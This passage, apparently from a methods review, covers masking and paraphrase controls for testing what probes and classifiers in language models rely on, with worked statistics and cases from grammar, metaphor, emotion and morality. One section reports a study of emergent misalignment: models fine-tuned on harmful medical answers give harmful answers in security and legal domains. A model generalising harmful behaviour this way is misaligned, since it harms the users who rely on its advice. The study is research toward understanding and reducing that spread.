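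The paired test over sentences has the same limitation. It can show that masking "gun" causes a larger drop than masking an average content word in the same sentences. But many ordinary words also cause a larger drop than average when masked, and with enough sentences those differences would be statistically significant too.

To learn whether "gun" is unusual, the researcher can calculate the excess drop for 20 other words, each on the sentences that contain it. Suppose these average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. An excess drop of 1.2 for "gun" then gives $t$ = 2.3, so "gun" stands out. If the standard deviation were 0.9, $t$ would be only 1.3, and "gun" would be within the normal range. The 20 control drops from random masking lie close together because each averages over hundreds of different words, so a single word's drop can easily exceed them. Masking words takes little compute,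 so the researcher could use 200 comparison words instead of 20, provided that enough sentences contain each one.

### Showing that the drops are equal

Probe B from the earlier example lost 12 points with "gun" masked and 11 with a control word masked. This 1-point difference would not be statistically significant, but that alone doesn't show that the drops are equal. A small or noisy test set could produce a nonsignificant difference even if B relied on "gun".

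An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain the usual version in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*. The researcher first sets an upper and a lower bound, then tests two hypotheses, that the true difference lies above the upper bound and that it lies below the lower one. If she can reject both at the 5% level, she can call the drops practically equivalent. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the bounds gives the same result.

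Suppose she uses one control word per sentence and decides in advance that an excess drop of less than 4 points is negligible. Probe B classifies 12 of the 200 sentences correctly when the control word is masked but not when "gun" is masked, and the reverse is true for 10. The other 178 don't affect the difference between the two drops.

| Test sentences | Excess drop | 90% interval | Equivalent within ±4 points? |
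|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | −2.9 to 4.9 | Not shown |
| 2,000, with the same proportions | 1 | −0.2 to 2.2 | Yes |

With 200 sentences the result is inconclusive, because B's excess drop could still be nearly 5 points. With enough sentences, an excess drop of 1 point would be statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

The choice of bounds is partly a judgement, and the researcher should explain it. Tomek and colleagues consider a drug that halves the force of a muscle. Earlier work suggests that a pH change of about 0.3 might explain the loss, so they propose bounds of ±0.1. A change within those bounds would be evidence that acidity alone does not explain the loss. Similarly, a researcher could use a separate set of sentences to estimate how large the excess drop would be if reliance on "gun" explained the whole target drop, and set her bounds at a third of that. Lakens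 (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, provides software that runs such tests and estimates the sample size they need.

### Edits to prompts and matched paraphrases

A similar problem arises when researchers change one detail of a prompt, such as a patient's gender, to see whether a language model's answer depends on it. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem in terms of causal inference. Changing "male" to "female" is a compound treatment, because it changes both the patient's gender and the prompt's wording. Researchers can also change the gender in other ways, such as swapping the pronouns or stating the gender outright. If the model reacts differently to each, "the effect of gender" has no single value. Masking "gun" is also a compound treatment, because it removes the word and leaves a gap.

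Yang and colleagues estimate how much of a gender edit's effect comes from changing the wording at all. They measure the share of a prompt's tokens that the edit changes, then have GPT-5.2 paraphrase the original prompt, changing about the same share. On one medical question, paraphrases that altered 5% of the tokens changed the answer in 6% of cases, and paraphrases that altered 60% changed it in 14%. Comparing a small edit with a large paraphrase would therefore make the model seem less sensitive to the edit than it is.

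The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of answers that change. It misses any shift that leaves the answer the same, so Yang and colleagues also use the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's answer probabilities before and after an edit, $P$ and $Q$:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}$$

$M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$, and $k$ runs over the possible answers. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer stays the same, but the divergence is about 0.02. For each prompt, the researchers subtract the divergence after the paraphrase from the divergence after the edit, then run a paired t-test on the differences.

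They first tried this on 919 questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, after removing those where gender was clinically relevant. The two models were smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1:

| Model | Answers changed by gender swap | Answers changed by paraphrase | p (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

The smaller model changed its answer more often after a gender swap, but almost as often after a paraphrase. Only the larger model showed a significant effect of gender beyond that of rewording, and the effect was small. The divergence showed the same pattern.

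The main experiment re-examined MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions. An earlier study had used it to argue that gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence human experts. Yang and colleagues ran 120 tests, covering four kinds of edit, three questions, five measures and two Llama models. After a correction for multiple tests, only five were significant, all involving Llama 3.1 8B and edits that made the writing more colourful. None of the gender edits had a significant effect.

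Gender may still have an effect despite these results, because a hundred cases give limited statistical power. A paraphrase can also change the meaning slightly, which makes the comparison stricter than intended. Yang and colleagues read a non-significant result as "indistinguishable from paraphrasing". The five significant results have a weakness too, because for edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came close to the target size, and the rest changed too little. Yang and colleagues don't expect this mismatch to explain the effect, since half of the colourful edits had paraphrases that reached at least 97% of the target.

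The method can detect real effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, the gender swap changed 87% of the smaller Llama model's answers, far more than a paraphrase did. In a subtler test, two Qwen3 models decided whether each person described in Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies, was a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography's gendered words to female ones lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, but these log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so the answer rarely changed. In the larger model, the gender swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did, although the shift in log-odds was highly significant.

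A weaker comparison would have led to different conclusions about MedPerturb. Language models often choose their answers partly at random, so the researchers also compared each edit with repeated answers to the unchanged prompt. In this comparison, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed a significant effect, but only 2 of those 14 were also significant against paraphrases. The two tests use different statistics, so the choice of comparison may not explain the whole gap.

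### What applies to probes

The general approach applies directly to a linear probe, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence isn't needed, because the change in the probe's log-odds shows the direction of a shift as well as its size. The divergence is the same whether masking "gun" lowers a danger probability from 50% to 20% or masking another word raises it from 50% to 80%.

Paraphrasing can't replace masking control words, because a good paraphrase removes no information and leaves no gap. A paraphrase that keeps "gun", such as "The man aimed a gun at the cashier", can still be useful as an additional condition. A large change in the score would show that the probe is sensitive to phrasing, as the harmful-request probes of Wang, Wei and colleagues were.

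Random variation between answers has no equivalent in a trained probe, which gives the same score every time it receives the same hidden state.

Results about a model's answers also don't predict what a probe relies on. Zhao and colleagues trained linear classifiers, which are much like probes, on the neurons that most influenced the audio models' answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, these classifiers scored 0.92 to 0.97 at separating healthy from impaired speakers, while the models' own answers scored 0.67 to 0.84. Classifiers trained on the same number of randomly chosen neurons did about as well. A probe can therefore use information that has little influence on the model's answer, so the researcher has to run the masking comparison on the probe's own scores.

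## Cases from grammar and figurative language

Few studies of grammar or metaphor have tested one fixed probe on intact text, on text with a target word masked, and on text with a control word masked. Several have run part of this comparison or used another method to test whether a classifier depends on one word.

### Masked neighbours in 42 languages

In *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models*, Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues trained probes on 247 grammatical tasks in 42 languages. Each probe predicts one feature of one word, such as the tense of "read" in "I read your letter yesterday". That word is also the target word, because its form often indicates the feature, as the ending of "letters" indicates a plural.

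They used mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, multilingual versions of BERT and RoBERTa that each support about 100 languages, and left both models unchanged. The probe, a small network with one hidden layer, took as input the hidden states at the last token of the target word. Each task had 2,000 training sentences and 200 test sentences, and no target word occurred in both sets.

The researchers masked either the target word or some of its neighbours. In a further condition, they kept the target word in place and shuffled the rest of the sentence. They measured the effect of each change as the share of its accuracy that a probe lost:

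$$\text{effect} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{changed}}}{A_{\text{intact}}}$$

| Condition | Accuracy, mBERT | Accuracy, XLM-RoBERTa | Effect, mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90.4% | 91.8% | |
| Target word masked | 75.8% | 80.0% | 16.2% |
| Two preceding words masked | 88.4% | 90.3% | 2.3% |
| Two following words masked | 89.1% | 90.9% | 1.5% |
| All four neighbours masked | 86.0% | 87.9% | 5.0% |
| Other words shuffled | 84.6% | 86.1% | 6.7% |

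Masking the target word lowered mBERT's score by 14.6 points, and masking all four neighbours lowered it by 4.4. If the neighbours counted as control words, the excess drop would be 10.2 points.

Neighbours are a poor substitute for random words, though, because they often carry information about the label. In many languages an adjective agrees with its noun in gender and number, and in German the article is often the only sign of a noun's case. The researchers also hid two or four neighbours at a time, but only one target word. Both problems make the control drop too large, so the excess drop is probably too small.

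Another difference has the opposite effect. The probe reads the hidden state at the target word's position, so masking the target, unlike masking a neighbour, replaces the token at that position.

Because the masks were present in training too, the 14.6 points measure only what a retrained probe can't recover without the target word.

The researchers did check the neighbour masks by training probes on versions of both models with random weights, which have learned nothing about how words relate. Masking neighbours or shuffling the sentence hardly affected these probes. A gap next to the target word therefore does little damage in itself, although a trained model may react to gaps in ways that an untrained one can't.

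### Where the neighbours matter more than the word

The averages hide large differences between languages. In the Uralic family, which includes Finnish and Hungarian, masking the target word lowered accuracy by over 20%, while shuffling the other words had almost no effect. These languages mark grammar with endings on the word itself. The two Indic languages, Hindi and Urdu, showed nearly the opposite pattern. For tasks about case, masking the two words after the target lowered accuracy by over 20%, while masking the two before it had almost no effect.

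The reason is that a Hindi or Urdu noun takes the oblique case only when a postposition, the equivalent of a preposition, follows it, so the next word is almost enough to identify the case. Anyone who used following words as controls here would remove the best clue in the sentence, find a negative excess drop, and might mistakenly conclude that the probe barely used the target word.

Within a language family, the effect of masking often varied between tasks by more than its average size. But the effects were very similar in the two models, and Acs and colleagues conclude that the masks reveal more about the languages' grammar than about the models.

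### Shapley values

Masking one word understates its contribution if other words carry the same information. Acs and colleagues therefore also calculated Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The players here are nine positions: the target word, three positions on each side of it, and two groups for all the words further to the left and right. For each task, the researchers measured accuracy with all 2⁹ = 512 combinations of masked and visible positions. The value of position $i$ is

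$$\varphi(i) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ = 9 positions and $S$ is any set of visible positions that excludes $i$. $v(S)$ is the accuracy with only those positions visible, rescaled to 0 with everything masked and 100 with nothing masked. The formula gives the average gain from revealing position $i$ across all possible orders of revealing the nine positions.

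Suppose a danger probe is 90% accurate when "gun", "trigger" or both are visible, and 50% accurate when neither is. Masking either word alone does not lower accuracy. In the Shapley calculation, "gun" adds 40 points if it is revealed first and none if "trigger" is already visible, so each word gets the average, 20 points.

For mBERT, the target word accounted for 58.9% of the total Shapley value, the words before it for 24.3% and the words after it for 16.7%. Masking only the target word had suggested a smaller role. It removed 14.6 of roughly 49 possible points, or about 30%, since accuracy with everything masked is close to that of always giving the most common label, which averages 41.0%. The target word's Shapley share is about twice as large because the word matters much more when its neighbours are hidden too.

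Together, the words more than three positions from the target contributed only about 11%. They are the study's closest match to randomly drawn control words, and their small share suggests that masking one of them would have done little harm in most tasks. In 28 of the 247 tasks, a neighbouring position was more informative than the target word. For grammatical case in Hindi proper nouns, the target word's contribution was −12%, so on average the probes did better without it.

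Acs and colleagues did not include a control that masked one random word, but general sensitivity to missing words is unlikely to explain results this lopsided. In most of their tasks, the target word carries more of the information a probe can use than any other position does. They did not measure how strongly a probe trained on intact sentences would rely on that word.

### Metaphor datasets that context can solve

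Metaphor detection seems to require attention to one expression. "Dark" is metaphorical in "a dark age" but literal in "dark colors". In *Construction Artifacts in Metaphor Identification Datasets*, Boisson, Espinosa-Anke and Camacho-Collados (2023) tested whether classifiers need the expression at all. They fine-tuned BERT on three kinds of input: the full sentence with the expression marked, the expression alone, and the sentence with the expression masked. Since fine-tuning changes the whole model, these classifiers aren't probes.

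The table shows some of their results when no expression occurred in both training and test data. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for metaphorical and literal uses.

| Dataset | Contents | Full sentence | Expression only | Expression masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARD_V | Matched sentences written for psychology experiments | 86.0 | 47.1 | 82.1 |
| TroFi | Newspaper sentences with 50 chosen verbs | 81.2 | 55.8 | 77.3 |
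| GUT | Adjective-noun pairs | 95.0 | 43.6 | 94.0 |
| MAGPIE | Sentences with possible idioms | 87.7 | 79.9 | 78.4 |
| CHAK | Near-identical sentences with different verbs | 59.9 | 70.1 | 38.8 |
| VUAC_BO | The researchers' own sample from an annotated corpus | 82.0 | 64.5 | 72.4 |

In the first three datasets, masking the expression lowers the score by at most 4 points. The masked score comes from a different classifier, trained without the expression, so it isn't evidence that the classifier trained on full sentences ignores the expression. The high masked scores show that the surrounding words are enough to predict most of the labels in these datasets. A classifier could therefore score well on TroFi without having learned to judge whether a verb is metaphorical.

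Boisson and colleagues attribute these shortcuts to the way the datasets were built. For VUAC_BO, they used a corpus in which annotators had judged every word, and chose literal examples of expressions that also occurred as metaphors. On this dataset, masking lowered the score by 9.6 points to 72.4. That is still well above guessing, so some of the context's predictive power may be a genuine property of metaphor. They note that asking people to do the same three tasks would help explain the results.

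CHAK shows how much sentence design matters. Its sentences come in groups of three that share the same context but have different verbs, one literal and two metaphorical. The context therefore can't distinguish the literal sentence from the metaphorical ones, and the masked score of 38.8 is about what a classifier would get by always answering "metaphor".

The study has no condition with another word masked, so it can't separate the effect of losing the expression from the effect of having a gap. This matters little for its main conclusion, since a gap could only lower the masked scores, and they are high anyway. It matters more for the 9.6-point fall in VUAC_BO, some of which could come from the gap alone.

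A later study, *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?* (2026), fine-tuned a model to detect metaphorical verbs, then kept it fixed and masked the verb only in the test sentences. It also trained a classifier on the verb's initial vector, which contains no information from the context.

| Test verbs | Full sentence | Verb masked | Verb alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 0.817 | 0.746 | 0.689 |
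| Not seen in training | 0.671 | 0.681 | 0.551 |

No control word was masked here either, but the unseen verbs provide a partial substitute. Masking them left the same kind of gap in the same grammatical role, and the same model's score didn't fall. The 7-point fall on familiar verbs is therefore less likely to be general damage from a missing word, and probably reflects what the model had learned about those verbs. The substitute is imperfect because the two sets contain different sentences. The unfamiliar verbs may also have misled the model, and the benefit of removing them could have hidden the damage done by the gap.

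### Masking metaphors in the training data

Hu, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models*, ran a control with random tokens, but they masked a model's training text. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on harmful material in one field starts giving harmful answers in others. They suspected that metaphors help this behaviour spread, because a metaphor describes one field in terms of another.

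Their training data was about 19,000 questions with harmful medical answers. An unmodified copy of Qwen3-32B marked 49,772 metaphors in the data. The researchers made one version with the metaphors masked and another with the same number of random tokens masked, then fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each version. They masked the metaphors instead of rewriting them in literal language because a rewrite can change the meaning or tone and has no obvious random equivalent. The unmodified Qwen3-32B also graded the fine-tuned models' answers to new questions on a five-level scale of harm, and the table gives the share in the top two levels.

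| Model | Questions | Random tokens masked | Metaphors masked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Security | 47.1% | 28.8% | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Legal | 28.0% | 19.3% | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 18.3% | 15.7% | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Security | 37.0% | 35.2% | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Legal | 47.0% | 44.2% | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | TruthfulQA | 50.8% | 46.0% | 4.8 |

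All six differences are in the same direction, but only the larger model has a big one. With 400 security questions, a gap of 18.3 points is far too large to come from the choice of questions. It could still come from chance differences between training runs, which the published results don't measure.

The test questions contained no masks, so unfamiliar gaps can't have disturbed the models' answers. The masks changed what the models learned. The equivalent for the danger probe would be to mask "gun" in its training sentences and then test it on intact ones. A large difference would show that the word had influenced training, but not that the finished probe depends on seeing it.

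The random control matches the number of masked tokens but not much else. Random tokens include articles and punctuation, while metaphors are mostly content words. Whole phrases, such as "attacked my argument", also count as metaphors under the detector's instructions, so masking a metaphor can leave a longer gap than masking scattered tokens. The version with masked metaphors may therefore have contained less of the harmful advice. Masking random content words in phrases of the same length would test this.

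The metaphor detector's inaccuracy is a further weakness. On a standard collection of annotated metaphors, it found 45% of the metaphors, and only 49% of the words it marked were metaphors. Hu and colleagues point out that missed metaphors should make the measured difference smaller. False detections are harder to dismiss, because masking literal words could also reduce the harm a model learns.

The grader doesn't seem to have created the result. The researchers rated a sample of the models' reasoning themselves, and their published counts cover 100 cases per condition. They placed 66 cases in the top two levels after random masking and 37 after metaphor masking, a larger gap than the grader's 54 and 42.

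The main comparison lacks an intact condition. The paper also lists the percentage of harmful security answers from Qwen3-32B after different numbers of passes through the medical data. After 20 passes it is 47.1%, the same as with random masks. The description doesn't make clear whether that run used intact text. If it did, masking random tokens had no effect on this figure.

Another experiment lacks a random control. The researchers gave the DeepSeek model additional training on poems before the harmful fine-tuning, this time on legal advice. Harmful security answers rose from 7.0% without poetry to 16.4% with it, and to 12.9% when the poems' metaphors were masked. Because the experiment did not include poems with random tokens masked, it cannot show whether the 3.5-point reduction comes from losing the metaphors or from damaging the poems. The main experiment supports the conclusion that,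 for one large model, the phrases the detector marked contributed more to the spread of harmful behaviour than random tokens did, which is a narrower claim than the paper's title.

### "Day to day" and what the nouns alone reveal

Researchers can also estimate how well a classifier could do using only a suspicious word. Scivetti and Schneider (2025), in *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT*, did this for phrases such as "day to day" and "face to face", which linguists call noun-preposition-noun constructions. A construction is a form paired with a meaning that its individual words don't fully predict.

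The researchers trained a linear probe to distinguish real examples of the construction from lookalikes, such as "sticking plastic to plastic", using BERT's hidden state for "to". Some nouns are a strong clue because the construction tends to occur with units of time and parts of the body. The researchers therefore made sure that no noun appeared in both the training and test sets, and used at most 20 sentences per noun.

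A probe that has learned about "day" may still recognise "week" because the two nouns have similar vectors. To measure this, Scivetti and Schneider trained a classifier on only the nouns' GloVe vectors, which are the same in every context. The classifier was about 68% accurate, while the BERT probe exceeded 90% by layer 5. A control task in the style of Hewitt and Liang, with a random label for each noun, gave results near chance.

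The gap of more than 20 points is good evidence that the probe uses something besides the general meaning of the nouns, though the nouns could still account for part of its accuracy. Other words in the sentence could also help, such as the verb "sticking", which wasn't in the GloVe classifier's input.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed the word order without retraining the probe. They turned "Go room to room" into "Go to room room" or "Go room room to", and in two other versions also dropped one of the nouns. A probe that only detected the nouns and "to" should still have accepted the reordered phrases. The probe often accepted them in the first three layers but mostly rejected them in later layers, with the best results at layer 9.

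The probe had not been trained on ungrammatical text, so it might reject any scrambled sentence. Scivetti and Schneider suggest that it may react to ungrammaticality. The study lacks a control sentence that keeps "room to room" intact and swaps two other words. If the probe still accepted the construction in that sentence, its rejection of "to room room" would be specific to the phrase.

They also left out a masking comparison, which would show how much the trained probe relies on the nouns. A researcher would have to mask both occurrences of "day", because masking only one would leave the other in place, and mask two control words in the control condition. *'Layer su Layer'* (2026) studies the same construction in Italian, where different versions of the pattern share many of their nouns, so the nouns alone should be less help in telling the versions apart.

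### How strongly a sentence demands "so"

In *Constructions Are So Difficult That Even Large Language Models Get Them Right*, Zhou, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) collected sentences containing "so ... that" to test whether language models can tell their different meanings apart. In "I was so happy that I cried", the happiness caused the tears. In "I was so happy that I was freed", the freedom caused the happiness. In "I was so certain that I saw you", neither part caused the other.

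In one of their tests, the researchers deleted "so" from sentences like "I was so happy that I cried". The result, "I was happy that I cried", is grammatical, but now the crying causes the happiness. A mask token would have left both meanings open. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 whether the shorter sentence followed from the longer one. The models were right less than 10% of the time when "so" marked a cause and about 90% of the time otherwise, because they nearly always answered yes.

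Zhou and colleagues also trained probes, with no adjective in both the training and test data. Even so, a probe given only the adjective's hidden state beat a word-counting baseline at separating the "certain" sentences from the "freed" sentences. The probe may have learned the difference between adjectives of belief and adjectives of feeling, and the new adjectives in the test data still belong to one of those groups. Excluding shared words can't prevent this, which is why the GloVe baseline for "day to day" is useful.

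In *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions*, Rozner, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) masked "so" and recorded the probability that RoBERTa gave it in the gap, without training a probe. The probability should be high in "It was so big that it fell over", which needs "so", and lower in the "certain" and "freed" sentences, where another word, such as "very", could replace it. A cut-off at 0.78 sorted 272 of 277 sentences correctly (98.2%), and any cut-off between 0.6 and 0.9 worked almost as well. The count was slightly lower before the researchers reviewed 11 apparent errors and found that six came from wrong labels or unsuitable sentences. Because they checked only the errors, the review could raise the score but not lower it.

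Rozner and colleagues reversed the usual masking test by measuring how well the remaining words predict the missing one, which is another form of the surprisal of "so". The other two sentence types act as the control because they contain the same word in the same place. RoBERTa's predictions distinguish sentences that require "so" from sentences that merely allow it, but this does not show whether a probe trained to detect causes would rely on "so".

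To find out which words create the demand for "so", Rozner and colleagues masked a second word as well:

$$a_{i,j} = \text{JSD}\left(P_i^{\,i \text{ masked}},\; P_i^{\,i \text{ and } j \text{ masked}}\right)$$

$P_i$ is the model's probability for every possible word at position $i$, and JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities. A large value means word $j$ strongly affects the model's predictions at position $i$.

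One of their experiments comes close to an ideal masking control. In "I was so excited that I saw you that I told my Mom", only the second "that" introduces the result of the excitement. Masking either "that" removes the same word, so length and frequency don't differ. In all 31 test sentences of this kind, masking the "that" before the result changed the prediction for "so" the most. The two words differ in position, but closeness to "so" can't explain the result, because the "that" with the stronger effect was further away in the example.

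In a weaker experiment, the researchers tried to separate the "certain" sentences from the "freed" sentences using effects between pairs of words. All 49 effects together didn't separate the two groups. The five that differed most did, but the researchers chose those five using the same 40 sentences, which can produce a separation by chance.

They also applied the method to "day after day" and similar phrases, using 100 randomly chosen nouns. When one noun was masked, RoBERTa generally predicted a repeat of the other if the preposition was "after" or "upon", but less so with "by" or "to". *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) found a similar pattern in models trained on much less text, which gave higher probabilities to more acceptable phrases.

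Two further examples show the limits of the method. In "Alice went to the hardware store and bought a hammer", "hardware" and "hammer" affect each other because of their meanings, although no grammatical pattern connects them. In "My favorite band is Green Day", masking "band" greatly changes what RoBERTa predicts in place of the band's name. In "I saw my favorite band Green Day in concert", the effect almost disappears, because either "band" or "concert" alone is enough to suggest a band.

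## Cases from probes for emotion, morality and other abstract properties

A probe for verb tense has an obvious word to mask, the verb. Choosing one word is harder for anger, moral judgement or deceit, because a writer can convey them without naming them, and the words that name them also occur in texts where the property is absent. Researchers studying such properties have mostly rewritten whole texts instead of masking single words, and few have tested the effect of an equally large but irrelevant change.

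### Anger or the word "furious"

A probe that detects anger in "I am absolutely furious about this" may have learned to recognise anger, or only the word "furious". Masking the word would do little to show which, because almost nothing else in the sentence expresses anger. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) instead wrote 96 short scenes that convey an emotion through the situation alone. One describes a kitchen table for two with an untouched plate, cold coffee, a photo and a small urn. Most readers will recognise grief, although no word names it.

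The scenes cover eight emotions, each in three topics, so that a probe can't identify grief just by detecting bereavement. Keeman added 96 neutral texts on the same topics and trained linear probes on the hidden states of six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The results are reported as AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

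Probes separated emotional from neutral scenes almost perfectly in every model, starting in the early layers. Telling the eight emotions apart was slightly harder, with AUCs of 0.933 to 0.989. Probes trained and tested on crowdsourced texts full of emotion words reached at least 0.999.

The emotional scenes were also more vivid than the neutral ones, so a probe might have detected vividness rather than emotion. To check, Keeman gave the trained probe 24 neutral texts with similar detail, length and sentence structure. It assigned them an average 0.04 probability of being emotional and flagged none, while the emotional scenes averaged 0.999.

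The scores for the two kinds of text come from different probes, so the gap between them isn't a target drop. A transfer test comes closer, because it trains a probe on one kind of text and tests it unchanged on the other. The table gives the AUCs for the three models without instruction training.

| Model | Trained and tested with emotion words | Trained with, tested without | Trained and tested without | Trained without, tested with |
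|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.000 | 0.852 | 0.954 | 0.961 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.927 | 0.988 | 0.947 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.989 | 0.958 |

Probes trained on texts with emotion words scored 0.06 to 0.15 lower on texts without them. Some of that drop could come from the change in style, since the two collections have different authors and subjects. The last column gives a rough estimate of this effect by showing the reverse transfer, from texts without emotion words to texts with them. In the two larger models, scores fell by 0.03 to 0.04, about half the drop in the other direction. The change in style may account for more than that, because texts with emotion words are easier to classify. In the smallest model, the reverse transfer did not lower scores, so its drop of 0.15 is more likely to reflect reliance on emotion words.

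Keeman concludes that the probes do not merely detect keywords. This is convincing for words that name emotions, but the scenes may differ from the neutral texts in other vocabulary. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026), a larger collection, pairs 192 scenes with neutral versions that keep the characters, setting and approximate length. In one pair, a man looks at the statement for his daughter's college fund. In the angry version, he has thrown the papers on the floor, the balance is zero and his brother has signed six withdrawals. In the neutral version, he has sorted the papers, the balance has grown and the account shows six deposits. Neither version contains a word for anger, but a probe could still learn that "thrown" and "withdrawal" tend to occur in emotional scenes.

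Keeman's checks point to such differences. A standard list of positive and negative words gave the emotional scenes an average negativity score of 0.031, compared with 0.011 for the neutral versions. The matching words included "death", "died" and "wrong", but none that named an emotion. An existing emotion classifier, trained on Reddit comments, identified the right emotion in only 5.2% of the scenes, compared with 82.5% of texts with emotion words. So the scenes lack the cues this classifier relies on, but a classifier trained on the scenes might rely on other words.

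### How far vocabulary alone can go

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how well a classifier can do using only vocabulary. The experiments used static word vectors, such as the GloVe vectors in the "day to day" study, which summarise which words tend to appear near each other in a large collection of text. Barenholtz represented each text by the average of its word vectors, which does not depend on word order or context.

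In one experiment, Barenholtz followed the method of an earlier study of emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that study, a language model wrote stories about characters with a given emotion and was told never to use the emotion's name or a synonym. The original stories weren't available, so Barenholtz used 709 that another researcher had generated with the same instructions. On new topics, averaged vectors separated each of 12 emotions from the rest with an average AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. Their accuracy in identifying a story's emotion was 41 to 51%, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common one.

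Even the vector for the emotion's name, which used no stories, gave an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80. The ban had removed the word "grief" but left the words that usually appear around it.

A second experiment used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments with 27 emotion labels. A classifier using averaged vectors reached an AUC of 0.79 to 0.82. When Barenholtz removed every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym, the AUC fell by only about 0.01. This classifier has no information beyond vocabulary, so the small fall can't mean that it learned something deeper, though a researcher might have drawn that conclusion if a probe on hidden states had shown the same result.

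The arithmetic explains why masking one word would also miss this kind of reliance. With $v_i$ as the vector of the $i$-th of $n$ words, a linear classifier's score is

$$z = w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\right) + b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w \cdot v_i) + b$$

Each word contributes $w \cdot v_i$, whatever the other words are. Suppose 16 words of an 80-word scene contribute 10 each, the rest contribute nothing, and $b$ is 0. The score is 160/80 = 2. Deleting one of the 16 lowers it to 150/79, or 1.90, and deleting any other word raises it to 160/79, or 2.03. The excess drop is only 0.13 and the label stays the same, although the classifier relies entirely on individual words.

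A probe can therefore stay accurate without the most obvious word, or even without any emotion words, and still depend on vocabulary. A static-vector classifier trained on the same texts is a useful baseline for checking this. Barenholtz didn't run one on Keeman's scenes, so it remains unclear how far vocabulary could explain Keeman's result.

The baseline can also show that an earlier check was too weak. Researchers had found that the hidden states of 25 language models separated sentences about pain from control sentences, including ones about fear and other negative emotions. An independent review tried to reproduce this by counting keywords, reached an AUC of at most 0.73 and concluded that the separation wasn't lexical. Averaged word vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88 on the same sentences, though the language models still did better, at 0.91 to 1.00. The models also separated pain from intense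 positive experiences, where the averaged vectors reached only 0.66 to 0.71.

Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack representations of emotion or pain. The models' advantage over the baseline could come from a representation of the situation, or from a richer record of how words are related in context. The baseline only shows how much success word associations alone can explain.

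### Moral judgement and the word "morally"

The prompt "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally" is about a moral matter, calls for a judgement and contains the word "morally". Any of these three features could activate a component that seems to represent morality. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) built a set of texts to tell their effects apart.

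They wrote pairs of phrases that differ in one to three tokens, such as "comforting" and "mocking" in the prompt above. Five annotators, who didn't know the intended categories, rated 242 pairs, and 227 met the criteria:

| Kind of pair | Number | Example of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting or mocking a crying child |
| Other norms (prudence, etiquette, taste, evidence) | 107 | Greeting or avoiding the host at a party |
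| Descriptive | 40 | A harvest after steady rain or severe drought |

Liga and colleagues gave these, with and without "morally" at the end, to 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They measured a model's judgement as the probability of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable", minus that of 14 negative ones. They defined the model's preference in a pair as the difference between its judgements of the two phrases.

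They first examined features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large learned set:

$$h \approx \sum_j a_j f_j$$

Here $f_j$ is a feature and $a_j$ is its activation, which is zero for most features in any given text. Researchers often name a feature after the texts that activate it, so they face the same question as with a probe. Liga and colleagues searched 14 sets of features, from seven of the models, for features that reacted more to moral pairs than to neutral ones, and found between 37 and 222 in each set.

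In one set, from Llama 3.2 1B, they then swapped the last words of moral and neutral prompts. The table gives the average activation of the 91 features they had found there.

| Phrase | Prompt ends in "morally" | Prompt ends in a neutral word, such as "typically" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

Replacing "morally" in the moral prompts lowered the activation by 0.143, while keeping the word and changing the topic lowered it by only 0.054. Unlike masking, the swap can also be used to test the effect of adding the word. Putting "morally" in neutral prompts raised the activation from almost nothing to about two thirds of its level on moral prompts with the same ending.

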